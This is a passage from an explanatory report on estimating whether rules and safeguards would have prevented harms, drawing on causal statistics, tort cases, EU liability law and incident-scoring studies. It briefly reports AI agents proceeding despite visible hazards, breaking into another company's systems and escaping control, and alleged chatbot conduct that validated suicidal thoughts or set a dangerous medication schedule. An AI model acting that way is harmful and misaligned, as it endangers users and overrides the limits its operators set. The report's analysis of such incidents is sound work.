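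Confounding can also hide an effect. In one of their invented cases, Mr A dies after choosing to take a drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who did not get it. From the trial alone, the probability of necessity is at least 12.5%. Outside the trial, 2 of every 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who avoided it. Combining the two sets of data gives a probability of necessity of 100%. All the deaths that would have happened without the drug were among patients who avoided it, so those who chose it and died would otherwise have lived.

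An analyst who overlooks a confounder, a factor that affects both exposure and outcome, may get a range that excludes the true value. In one of Musio and Dawid's examples, the correct range is 0.71 to 1, but ignoring the confounder gives 0 to 0.47.

### Why data on many cases rarely settle one

Even an ideal trial describes a group, which may contain very different cases. Dawid and colleagues imagine a headache trial in which 36% of patients recover with aspirin and 18% without it. For a patient who took aspirin and recovered, the minimum probability that the aspirin was responsible is 50%. But if half the patients are of a type that recovers 60% of the time with aspirin and 12% without, and the other half are of a type that recovers 12% of the time with aspirin and 24% without, the minimum is 80% for the first type and zero for the second.

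Harm rates for AI agents vary in a similar way. Wang and colleagues found that differences between the incidents they rebuilt explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. A harm rate averaged over many incidents is therefore a poor guide to the rate in any one of them.

Whether a safeguard works can still depend heavily on the model. Wang and colleagues took incidents that a model had repeated in most of its earlier runs. After each tool's output, they added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. Before the warning, the five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of runs. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs, and the worst model in 62%. The simple formula gives a minimum probability of prevention of about 97% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 27% and 37% for the worst model. If an incident report doesn't name the model,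 an analyst testing a rule that requires such warnings has to allow for both estimates.

Extra information can narrow the range. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) concerns characteristics measured before the exposure, such as the patient's type in the aspirin trial. Dawid and colleagues also show that recording an intermediate step can help, in one example narrowing the range from 60–100% to 60–76%. For an AI incident, that step might be whether an alert reached the staff. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends this to cases where the analyst knows only part of the causal structure.

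*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that observational and experimental data are almost never enough to answer counterfactual questions fully. A full answer also requires knowing the mechanism, as in the deleted database example, where the analyst had an equation for exactly when an approval step would work.

### Where the numbers come from

**Trials** give the best evidence on the third link, whether a safeguard breaks the sequence of causes, because an AI company can switch a safeguard on for a random half of its users. They give weaker evidence about how companies would respond to a law, because few companies build the most advanced models and a legislature can hardly apply a law to only some of them at random.

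**Natural experiments** can help with that second link. These are cases where an accident of timing or geography makes a rule apply to some cases and not to similar ones. New York City's hiring law covers jobs in the city, so researchers could compare how the same employers hire inside and outside the city. The comparison would have picked up the employer that stopped using automated tools only for New York jobs. It would mislead if the law led employers to change their practices everywhere, or if the city's jobs differed in other ways that affect the use of such tools.

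**Replays** take fewer resources than trials and can come closer to the actual incident. Wang and colleagues took 208 runs that had ended in harm and had the same model choose the first harmful step again, five times with nothing changed and five times after each of several single edits, such as showing the hazard or removing the task's request for the step. In 118 of the runs, at least one edit cut the harm by half or more. In 42, the model could already see the hazard and nearly always went ahead regardless of the edit. Keeping the history up to that step fixed accomplishes part of Pearl's first step, though only within a rebuilt version of the incident.

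**Expert estimates** are often the only evidence for the second and fourth links. To limit hindsight bias, the analyst can ask experts about each link separately, before telling them how the incident ended. Experts probably already know how a famous incident ended, so it may help to describe a similar company without naming it. The analyst should also report how much the experts disagree, because an average of 50% could come from experts who are all unsure or from two confident groups with opposite views.

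These sources can be combined in a single calculation. Tian and Pearl warn that the probability of necessity is too crude for a cause that works through several stages, as a law does, so the earlier links still need their own estimates. Suppose a trial gives a safeguard a probability of necessity of at least 75%, and the agents in the trial were free to try other routes, so the figure covers the third and fourth links together. With 0.9 for the first link and 0.6 for the second, the chance that the rule would have prevented the harm is between 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.75 ≈ 41% and 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 54%. Using the earlier ranges for the first two links widens this to 24–80%. If better evidence about the company's likely response fixed the second link at 0.6, the range would narrow to 36–60%.

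## How courts decide whether breaking a rule caused a harm

When an injured person shows that a defendant broke a safety law, the court still has to decide whether the injury would have happened if the defendant had obeyed it. This question is narrower than whether a new rule would have prevented an incident, because the law was already in force and the court doesn't have to predict whether the defendant would have complied.

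Suppose the council requires landlords to lock shared sheds, one landlord ignores the rule, and a thief takes a bicycle. To win compensation, the bicycle's owner has to prove factual causation, which here means that a lock would have kept the thief out. Courts usually apply the but-for test, though some use the NESS test or something like it when two causes were each enough to cause the harm.

The loss must also fall within the landlord's scope of liability (American lawyers often say "proximate cause"), which limits the kinds of harm a person must pay for. Theft would count, because preventing it is the obvious reason to require a lock. A passer-by who sheltered from the rain in the unlocked shed and tripped over a pedal might get no compensation, even though a lock would have prevented that injury too. The standard of proof sets how sure the court must be.

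### Breaches that did not decide the case

In 1915, a car struck a horse-drawn buggy in New York State and killed its driver, William Martin. His widow sued the motorist, who replied that Martin had been driving without the lights that state law required. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that driving without lights was negligent in itself, but that it counted against the widow's claim only if the missing lights had helped cause the crash. A jury could infer that they had, because the crash happened in the dark and the motorist had not seen the buggy. The same breach might have made no difference on a brightly lit street.

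*McWilliams v Sir William Arrol and Co Ltd* (1962) concerned a steel erector who fell 70 feet to his death from a tower. His employer had breached its duty by not providing a safety belt. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim because the evidence suggested he would not have worn one.

Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that when a regulation requires a safety appliance, a court will normally assume that the appliance is of some use and that a reasonable worker would use it. The claimant can usually rely on those assumptions until the employer produces evidence against them. Similarly, a claimant who sued an AI company for failing to install a required alarm could begin by assuming that staff would have acted on it. Records of staff ignoring earlier alarms, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June, would weaken the claim.

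The wording of the duty also mattered. The judges held that the employer did not have to instruct or urge the man to wear a belt. If the law had required employers to make sure workers wore belts, his refusal might not have defeated the claim.

In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a storm washed sheep off the deck of a ship. The shipowner had ignored an order to keep animals in pens, and pens would have kept the sheep on board. The sheep's owner still lost the case, because the order was meant to stop disease from spreading among animals, not to protect them from the sea.

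The decision shows why a court's rejection of a claim can mislead someone studying prevention, since obeying the order would have saved the sheep. A modern court could reach a similar result under SB 53. Legislators wrote the act mainly to reduce catastrophic risks, so a court might rule that a company's loss of some data to an escaped AI agent falls outside the act's purpose, even if compliance would have prevented the escape.

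### How sure the court has to be

In English and American civil cases, a claimant wins by showing that the claim is more likely true than not (a probability above 50%). German civil courts nominally require the judge to be fully convinced, so a claim that succeeds in England might fail in Germany on the same evidence.

A fixed threshold turns a probability into a yes or a no, as in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor failed to diagnose a patient's cancer, which delayed treatment by nine months. The trial judge found that the delay had cut the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected the claim by three votes to two because the patient would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment.

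In a group of 1,000 patients with the same odds, 420 would survive for ten years with prompt treatment, but only 250 would with delayed treatment. If the delay never helps anyone, it causes 170 of the 750 deaths. Each family can therefore show only a 23% chance that the delay was responsible, so the doctor pays for none of the 170 deaths. If the delay had instead cut survival from 70% to 20%, it would have caused 500 of the 800 deaths, and the doctor would have to pay for all 800.

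Some American courts avoid this by compensating a patient for the lost chance. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), the Supreme Court of Washington state let a claim go ahead even though a late diagnosis had only reduced the patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. If each of the 750 families received 23% of full compensation, the doctor would pay the equivalent of about 170 full awards, the number of deaths the delay caused.

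The objection is that most of the money would go to families whose relatives would have died anyway, and nobody could tell which families those were. But the all-or-nothing rule gives weak incentives to prevent some harms. An AI company could leave out a safeguard that would have prevented 30% of a certain kind of harm and still win every lawsuit over that harm.

English courts do value chances when a financial loss depends on what a third party would have done. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), solicitors had failed to warn a client about liabilities that came with a business it was buying. The client had to prove that it would probably have tried to renegotiate, but only that there was a real chance the seller would have agreed. Its compensation would reflect the size of that chance. This approach splits the second link into two parts, which would suit a case like Tumbler Ridge,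 where the outcome depended on OpenAI making a call and then on what the police did with it. However, English courts have generally refused to extend the approach to physical injury.

When the evidence is statistical, some American judges look for a doubled risk. In 1995 a federal appeals court required plaintiffs who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show that it more than doubled the risk. A risk ratio gives only a minimum for the probability that the harm would not have happened without the exposure, so a court that insists on doubling may reject some claims that are more likely true than not.

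### Who has to prove it

The claimant normally has to prove that breaking the rule caused the harm, but courts have sometimes moved the burden to the party that broke the rule. In 1869 the steamship *Pennsylvania*, going too fast in Atlantic fog, ran into a sailing ship whose crew was ringing a bell instead of sounding the foghorn the rules required. In *The Pennsylvania* (1873), the US Supreme Court held that a ship that breaks a rule meant to prevent collisions must show that the breach "could not have been" one of the causes. The sailing ship's owners could not show this, because a foghorn might have warned the steamship sooner, so the two sides shared the loss.

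Taken literally, this test is extremely strict, since even a 5% chance that a foghorn would have helped would count against the ship. A finding under this test therefore shows only that nobody could rule out the breach as a cause, not that obeying the rule would have prevented the collision.

British judges took a smaller step in *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972). James McGhee developed a skin disease after working in hot, dusty brick kilns. His employer provided no showers, so he cycled home caked in grime. Medical experts could say that the lack of showers materially increased his risk, but not that showers would probably have prevented the disease. Lord Reid called for "a broader view of causation", and McGhee won.

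The House of Lords later limited the idea in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988). Hospital staff had given a premature baby too much oxygen, and he lost most of his sight. Excess oxygen can cause this, but so can several conditions common in premature babies. The judges ordered a new trial because showing that the staff had added another possible cause did not prove that the oxygen was the actual one. Many AI incidents look more like the baby's case than McGhee's, since an agent's mistake might come from its training, its instructions, its tools or a hostile message.

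#### When the defendant holds the evidence

In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool with no witnesses. California law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or post a sign saying there was none, and it had done neither. A lifeguard might have saved them and would at least have seen what happened. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to the motel because the motel's breach was the reason the family lacked evidence.

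An AI company that breaks a record-keeping duty puts an injured person in much the same position. Even without a breach, the company usually holds the logs, the training records and the model itself. The main argument for shifting the burden is that the side that can find out what happened should have to explain it. A related argument is that shifting the burden gives the company a reason to keep its logs, since it gains in court by deleting them early if their absence hurts only the claimant.

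Critics answer that the company may not know either. Developers often cannot explain why a model did something, so a company that has to prove a missing safeguard made no difference may end up paying whenever a harm follows a breach. Even trivial breaches could then be very expensive. For example, a company that filed a safety report a week late might have to prove that the delay did not contribute to an unrelated failure.

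Courts can deal with part of this problem by ordering disclosure without shifting the burden of proof. Disclosure works well if good records exist and the claimant can afford experts to read them. The case for shifting the burden is strongest when the company never made the records, because disclosure then does little.

Who bears the burden of proof matters less when there is plenty of evidence. Lord Reid said in *McWilliams* that once all the evidence is in, "it rarely matters where the onus originally lay". If an investigation finds an 80% chance that a safeguard would have worked, the claimant wins whoever has the burden. But if the court can establish only that the chance is between 40% and 60%, the burden of proof decides the case.

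### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), shifts part of the burden of proof in claims over defective products and expressly covers software. Under a correction published in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products, so a claim in 2027 may depend on when the company released the software. Courts may also have to decide whether a major update turns an old chatbot into a new product.

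Article 10 begins with the traditional rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then lists situations in which a court must presume one or more of these.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires | The defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against this kind of damage | The defect |
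| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially for technical reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut every presumption. Article 9 lets a claimant with a plausible case obtain evidence from the defendant, within limits that protect trade secrets.

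Breaking a safety requirement only creates a presumption of a defect, and the claimant still needs a causal link. The requirement must also be meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, much as in *Gorris v Scott*.

Suppose a new car's automatic braking breaks a mandatory standard and the car hits a pedestrian. A court would presume that the car was defective. It would also presume that the defect caused the collision, because collisions are typical of faulty braking. The manufacturer could still win by showing that the pedestrian stepped out too late for any car to stop. A reconstruction like the NTSB's timeline of the Tempe crash could provide that evidence.

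These rules are harder to apply to a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Even if the claimant proved that the chatbot was defective, the defendant could dispute whether suicide is "typically consistent" with the defect, since suicide usually has many causes. The claimant could instead rely on the difficulty of proof, but would then have to show that the causal link is likely. If judges read "likely" as more than 50%, this option would help claimants little in countries that already use that standard, and more in Germany, where the standard is higher.

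The directive also covers only damage suffered by individuals, so Hugging Face could not have used it after OpenAI's agents broke in. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property or data, but excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes.

Lawmakers justified the easier burden by saying that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person" (quoted in the National Law Review). The EU's Court of Justice had already moved in this direction in 2017, when it let national courts infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine had caused an illness, even without scientific consensus (Mondaq, *Defective by design*).

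#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on a defendant's fault. The Council of the EU (2024) described it as setting common rules on "the disclosure of information and the burden of proof" in such claims.

It would have let a court presume that a company's breach of duty caused an AI system's output if the duty was meant to prevent the damage and the breach had probably influenced what the system did. The victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm. In the example of a biased hiring tool, a rejected applicant would not have had to show how the employer's failure to test the tool led to a low score, but would have had to show that the low score led to the rejection.

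The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters most for people such as that applicant, who suffered neither injury nor property damage. The Product Liability Directive does not cover them, so their claims depend on national law and on other EU rules, such as those against discrimination.

### Causation in lawsuits over AI chatbots

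American courts have received many lawsuits over deaths that followed conversations with chatbots but have so far said almost nothing about causation. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed the court records and found that by 25 October 2026 no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which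 the US Constitution would protect.

Conway decided only that the claims could go forward. At trial, Garcia would have had to show that the missing features made a difference. That might have been difficult for the age check, because Character.AI accepted American users aged 13 and over. Checking the boy's age would have helped only if the company had treated younger users differently, for example by restricting their conversations or alerting a parent.

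The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. The terms are not on the public docket. The case ended on 15 October with a dismissal that bars Garcia from bringing the same claims again. Three days earlier, Character.AI's maker had filed for bankruptcy. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) linked the filing to weak revenue as well as the lawsuits. The settlement is not evidence that the app caused the death, because companies settle to avoid legal costs and publicity as well as the risk of losing.

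#### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, his parents accuse the company of designing a defective product, failing to warn users and acting negligently. According to the family's law firm, Edelson (2026), the suit alleges that the chatbot made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

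OpenAI replied that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It argued that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used the chatbot, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the system (Booth, *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology*, 2025).

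OpenAI's argument about his earlier suicidal thoughts concerns the fourth link, whether the harm would have happened anyway. California juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. It need not be the only factor, but it doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it. An existing risk is therefore not a defence by itself, and OpenAI's argument is strong only if the company can show that he would probably have died even without the chatbot.

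The prompts to seek help resemble the safety belt in *McWilliams* because OpenAI can say it offered a safeguard that he did not use. That would be a good answer to a claim that ChatGPT should have displayed more such messages, but a poor one to a claim that it should have ended the conversations or alerted someone, since the repeated messages suggest that the system had detected the danger.

Whether the user misused the product mostly bears on the scope of liability and how to divide responsibility. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, for which others are not liable, but they make exceptions, for instance when the defendant's conduct produced an impulse that the person could not control. The family's claim that ChatGPT created a dependence therefore matters for scope of liability as well as for factual causation.

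The evidence in these cases is unusual because lawyers may have nearly every word that the user and the chatbot exchanged. Experts could rerun the conversations with a safer version of the model to see how it would have answered, but that would not show how the teenager would have responded. Jurors will also know how the conversations ended, which exposes them to hindsight bias.

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that Raine's case be handled together with 11 others, over his parents' objection (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By 1 December the group had 33 suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). They were still pending, and OpenAI was arguing that product liability law does not cover ChatGPT because it is a service.

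#### Suits that rely on breaking a specific law

Four of the early suits against OpenAI allege that it broke California's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. California's evidence code lets a court presume negligence from a breach if the breach caused the harm, the harm was of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect. These conditions combine *Martin v. Herzog* with *Gorris v. Scott*.

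The families should have little trouble meeting the purpose requirement, because the ban is meant to prevent suicide. Proving the breach may be harder, since the statute requires deliberate conduct and nobody at OpenAI wrote the messages.

A suit over the death of a woman with epilepsy raises the opposite problem. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported her parents' allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, and so in effect practised medicine without a licence. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient blamed her paralysis on an unlicensed chiropractor. The New York court held that the missing licence did not show negligence, because her injury depended on how well he had treated her. The parents' strongest evidence is therefore likely to be the schedule itself, since the lack of a licence made no difference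 if a licensed doctor would have recommended the same schedule.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) concludes that negligence and wrongful-death claims of this kind "will likely turn on the question of causation". State governments can often avoid that question by suing under consumer protection laws. Moen counts at least seven that sued OpenAI this way between June and October 2026. These suits usually depend on whether a company misled or mistreated consumers, so a state could win without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

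### What a verdict does not show about a new rule

When a claimant proves that a breach caused a harm, the verdict shows that obeying the rule would probably have prevented the harm. It doesn't show that passing the rule did much good, since the rule was already in force and at least one company broke it.

On the invented figures for a rule requiring staff to stop a test after an alert, the two questions have different answers. The rule would have had about a 30% chance of preventing the incident, which included a 0.9 chance that it applied and a 0.6 chance that staff would obey it. A court hearing a claim that the company had broken the rule would take both as given and ask only whether stopping the test would have worked. On the same figures, that chance is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, so the claimant would win.

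A claimant's defeat in court can be just as misleading about a rule's value. The employer in *McWilliams* did not have to pay, but a rule requiring safety belts could still have saved other workers who would have worn them. Unlike a court deciding about one victim, a legislature has to consider everyone a rule would affect, including people it would burden or harm.

Courts also consider only those who are sued or prosecuted. After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's relatives within weeks, and prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. No court had to decide whether a state permit rule or a federal review of safety plans would have saved Herzberg, because neither existed.

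## Scoring whole databases of incidents against a rule

Analysts can estimate how much harm a rule would prevent overall by rating how likely it would have been to stop each incident in a collection. This is called preventability scoring.

Suppose the council wants to know how many bicycle thefts its lock rule would prevent.

1. **Choose the incidents.** The council takes all 100 shed thefts that the police recorded last year. If it used only the thefts that residents mentioned when they asked for locks, the rule would look better than it is.
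2. **Fix the rule's text.** The scorers need to know which sheds the rule covers, when it starts and what the penalty is.
3. **Write the criteria.** A theft might count as preventable if the thief had no key and came through the unlocked door of a shed that the rule covers. If the police report doesn't mention the door, the scorer writes "unknown".
4. **Score independently.** Two people score every theft without seeing each other's answers. Both know how each theft ended, so written criteria also help to limit hindsight bias.
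5. **Measure agreement.**
6. **Report a range.**

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when most answers are the same. Suppose each scorer calls 10 of the 100 thefts preventable, and they give the same answer for 86. Two people who picked 10 thefts at random would agree on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Statisticians use a measure called kappa to allow for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

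= (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In this example, both scorers called the same 3 thefts preventable, and 17 thefts got that label from at least one scorer. So "between 3 and 17" describes the result better than the average of 10. Any thefts that both marked "unknown" would widen the range.

Mistakes about individual thefts partly cancel out over a large collection. But if both scorers overestimate how many landlords would install a lock, every score is too high, and scoring more thefts doesn't correct it.

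### Rail accidents that train control could have stopped

Positive train control (PTC) automatically slows or stops a train when the driver fails to. NTSB (2019) lists four kinds of accident it is designed to prevent: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains passing through a switch left in the wrong position.

The NTSB has counted 154 accidents it investigated that positive train control (PTC) would have prevented, from a collision at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969 to an accident at Carey, Ohio, in 2019 (NTSB, 2021). The agency estimated that PTC could have saved 303 lives and prevented 6,800 injuries over 50 years (CNN, 2019). That is about three accidents and six deaths a year.

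The count is more credible than most, because the NTSB had investigated the accidents itself and the four kinds of accident give scorers a fairly clear test. But it measures what the technology could prevent, and a law requiring the technology might prevent less. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's page *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, the PTC law that Congress passed in 2008 applies to the largest railroads' main lines that carry chemicals poisonous to inhale, and to main lines with regular intercity or commuter trains. An accident on a line that carries only grain could therefore be on the NTSB's list even though the law would not have required PTC there.

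The deadline also affects the score. Congress first told railroads to install PTC by the end of 2015, then moved the deadline to 2018 and let some railroads take until 2020. In December 2017 an Amtrak train crashed south of Seattle, killing three people, on a new route that did not yet have PTC, according to Associated Press' *Toll of railroads' speed control lag*. If PTC would have prevented the crash and the railroad would have met the original deadline, a scorer should credit the original law with preventing it, but not the amended law.

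### Chemical accidents outside the rules

In *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board scored incidents only for whether existing rules covered them. The board searched more than 40 sources for accidents in which a chemical reaction ran out of control. It found 167 serious ones that happened between January 1980 and June 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people.

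More than half of the incidents involved chemicals outside the process safety rules of both the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the EPA. These rules require companies to analyse and control the dangers of certain industrial processes. OSHA's rule covered a fixed list of chemicals, and OSHA chose the reactive ones using ratings that a fire safety association had designed for emergency crews. The ratings measure how unstable a chemical is by itself, but many accidents happen when chemicals mix. Only about 10% of the incidents involved a chemical with one of the top two published ratings, the ones OSHA used.

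An explosion and fire at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, killed five workers in April 1995. Water had probably leaked into a blender that held aluminium powder and sodium hydrosulfite, both of which react with it. The National Fire Protection Association rated the powder 1 and the hydrosulfite 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, too low for either to be on OSHA's list.

The CSB asked whether the rules of 2002 would have covered each incident, not whether the company had broken them. Its answer doesn't mean that a wider list would have prevented half of the accidents, because the other incidents involved chemicals the rules already covered. Those other incidents don't prove that the rules failed either, because the incidents go back to 1980, while OSHA issued its rule in 1992 and the EPA issued its own in 1996.

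An incident outside these rules may still have been covered by other law. EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards* reported that OSHA's head, John Henshaw, planned to rely on the general duty clause instead of extending the rule as the CSB recommended. The clause requires employers to protect workers from serious recognised hazards, whether or not a specific rule covers them.

There is much less evidence on prevention than on coverage. More than 90% of the incidents involved hazards that publicly available literature already described, so a rule requiring companies to look up known hazards might have helped. But the sources reported causes for only 20% of the incidents (about 33), and more than 60% of those (roughly 20) involved poor methods of identifying or evaluating hazards. A scorer following the criteria strictly would have to mark most of the other incidents "unknown".

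### The FAA's effectiveness scores

In 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed new limits on airline pilots' working hours and new minimum rest periods. To estimate the benefits, its staff reviewed accident reports from 1990 to 2009 and scored how well the proposal would have worked against each accident involving tired pilots. FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2010) gives the scale.

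| Score | What the rule would have done | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Directly addressed the causes the NTSB found, and very likely prevented the accident | 90% |
| 4 | Directly addressed most of the causes, and probably prevented the accident or reduced its risk | 75% |
| 3 | Directly addressed one of several causes, and probably reduced the risk | 50% |
| 2 | Addressed the causes in a general way, and probably reduced the risk | 35% |
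| 1 | Probably reduced the risk | 15% |
| 0 | Not reduced the risk | 0% |

Adding the percentages gives the expected number of accidents prevented. For example, three accidents with scores of 5, 3 and 0 count as 0.9 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.4 accidents. The FAA's scores added up to about 8 accidents over 20 years. The agency estimated that the rule would be 40% effective against passenger accidents in which fatigue played a part, and 58% effective against cargo accidents.

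The FAA then applied these percentages to the expected cost of such accidents over the next ten years.

| | Expected cost of accidents | Effectiveness | Benefit of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger flights | $1,430 million | 40% | $572 million |
| Cargo flights | $151 million | 58% | $87 million |
| Total | $1,581 million | | $659 million |

Complying would cost about $1,254 million, so the rule would have had to be about 79% effective overall to pay for itself. The FAA still concluded that the benefits justified the cost. It said that preventing one crash of a typical 150-seat airliner would be enough, and rested pilots would also avoid smaller accidents it had not counted.

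The FAA modelled its scoring on the work of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) describes how one of the team's groups studied crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. The group took 10 well-documented accident reports, wrote a detailed sequence of events for each, and listed what had gone wrong, including problems the reports had not explicitly noted. It proposed and rated remedies only after completing this analysis. A score produced this way is more reliable than one based on a summary of the accident, because the scorer has to identify the event that the remedy would have changed.

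*Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements*, a review by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, called the FAA's scoring "a black box" and gave the analysis one point out of five for empirical support. The criticism is partly fair, because the FAA describes scores 1, 2 and 3 all as meaning that the rule would probably have reduced the risk, but assigns them percentages that rise from 15% to 50%. If a score of 3 meant 35%, the three accidents in the example above would count as 1.25 instead of 1.4. However, the FAA put its scores for the individual accidents in the public docket, where critics could challenge them.

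The review also raised the possibility that pilots who are willing to fly when tired are less careful in general. If so, some of them might have crashed even after a good night's sleep, and the scores would be too high. Better accident reports would not fully answer this objection, because it concerns what kind of pilot gets into such accidents.

The FAA left cargo airlines out of the final rule, and a pilots' union sued. While preparing its defence, the agency found errors in its cost figures and had the analysis redone. *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (FAA, 2014) estimates that covering cargo flights would cost $452 million and bring benefits of about $3 million, or $10 million on the most favourable assumptions. The 2010 estimate of the benefits was $87 million. The two benefit estimates are not strictly comparable, because the FAA changed its methods between them, but the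 gap is far larger than any plausible disagreement about a few accident scores could produce.

### Nine provisions and 480 AI incidents

The closest equivalent for AI so far, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), looks for signs of compliance instead of estimating whether a rule would have prevented the incidents. It started with the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480.

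They compared these with nine provisions. Two came from the EU's AI Act, two from its data protection law (the GDPR), and five from a voluntary guide to managing AI risk by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An automated search looked for keywords in the news reports and other details in each record, then labelled the incident compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

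Article 72 of the AI Act requires post-market monitoring, which means continuing to check how a high-risk system performs after its release. The study found no evidence of such monitoring in 77.1% of the incidents. In 57.5% of incidents the organisation recalled, suspended or removed the system, but usually only after the harm had occurred and outsiders had applied pressure.

Compliance with Article 72 differed sharply by who detected the incident. Organisations detected 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring, and 21 of these (87.5%) were at least partly compliant. Journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders detected the remaining 456, of which 24 (5.3%) were at least partly compliant.

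Part of that gap comes from the study's method. The study treated how an incident came to light as evidence of whether the organisation monitored its system, so an incident caught by internal monitoring was likely to count as compliant. Mumtaz and colleagues add that 24 is a small number and that organisations with monitoring may be better run in other ways. They also note that the database probably misses incidents that companies find and fix privately.

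#### Why the study doesn't measure prevention

The labels describe only what became public. A company might monitor its system closely without any journalist mentioning it, and the search would find nothing. Compliance also doesn't guarantee prevention, since all 24 incidents that organisations detected themselves still happened.

Even with perfect information about monitoring, we could not tell how much harm it prevents, because a database leaves out the incidents that were prevented. The table compares two hypothetical scenarios.

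| | Monitoring prevents 90% of incidents | Monitoring prevents nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that monitor: incidents without monitoring | 100 | 10 |
| Companies that monitor: incidents that happen | 10 | 10 |
| Companies that don't monitor: incidents that happen | 100 | 100 |
| Share of recorded incidents with monitoring | 9% | 9% |

In both worlds the database contains 110 incidents, and 9% of them come from companies that monitor their systems. A monitoring law would prevent 90% of the incidents it applied to in one world and none in the other. To tell which world they are in, an analyst needs to know what share of all companies monitor, including companies that had no incidents.

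#### Applying a law to earlier events

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems were not due to start before August 2026. Those duties bound no company when the 480 incidents happened, so "non-compliant" in the study cannot mean that a company broke the law. The NIST guide is voluntary, so failing to follow it is not a breach of law either. The study also scored all 480 incidents against Article 72, which covers only high-risk systems.

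Scoring old incidents against a newer law is still reasonable if the question is what the law would have done had it taken effect earlier. The analyst also has to check that compliance was possible at that earlier date. The NTSB's list of rail accidents begins in 1969, but the PTC systems that railroads later installed rely on GPS, which did not exist then. A law passed in 1969 would have had to require an older form of train control, which might have stopped fewer trains.

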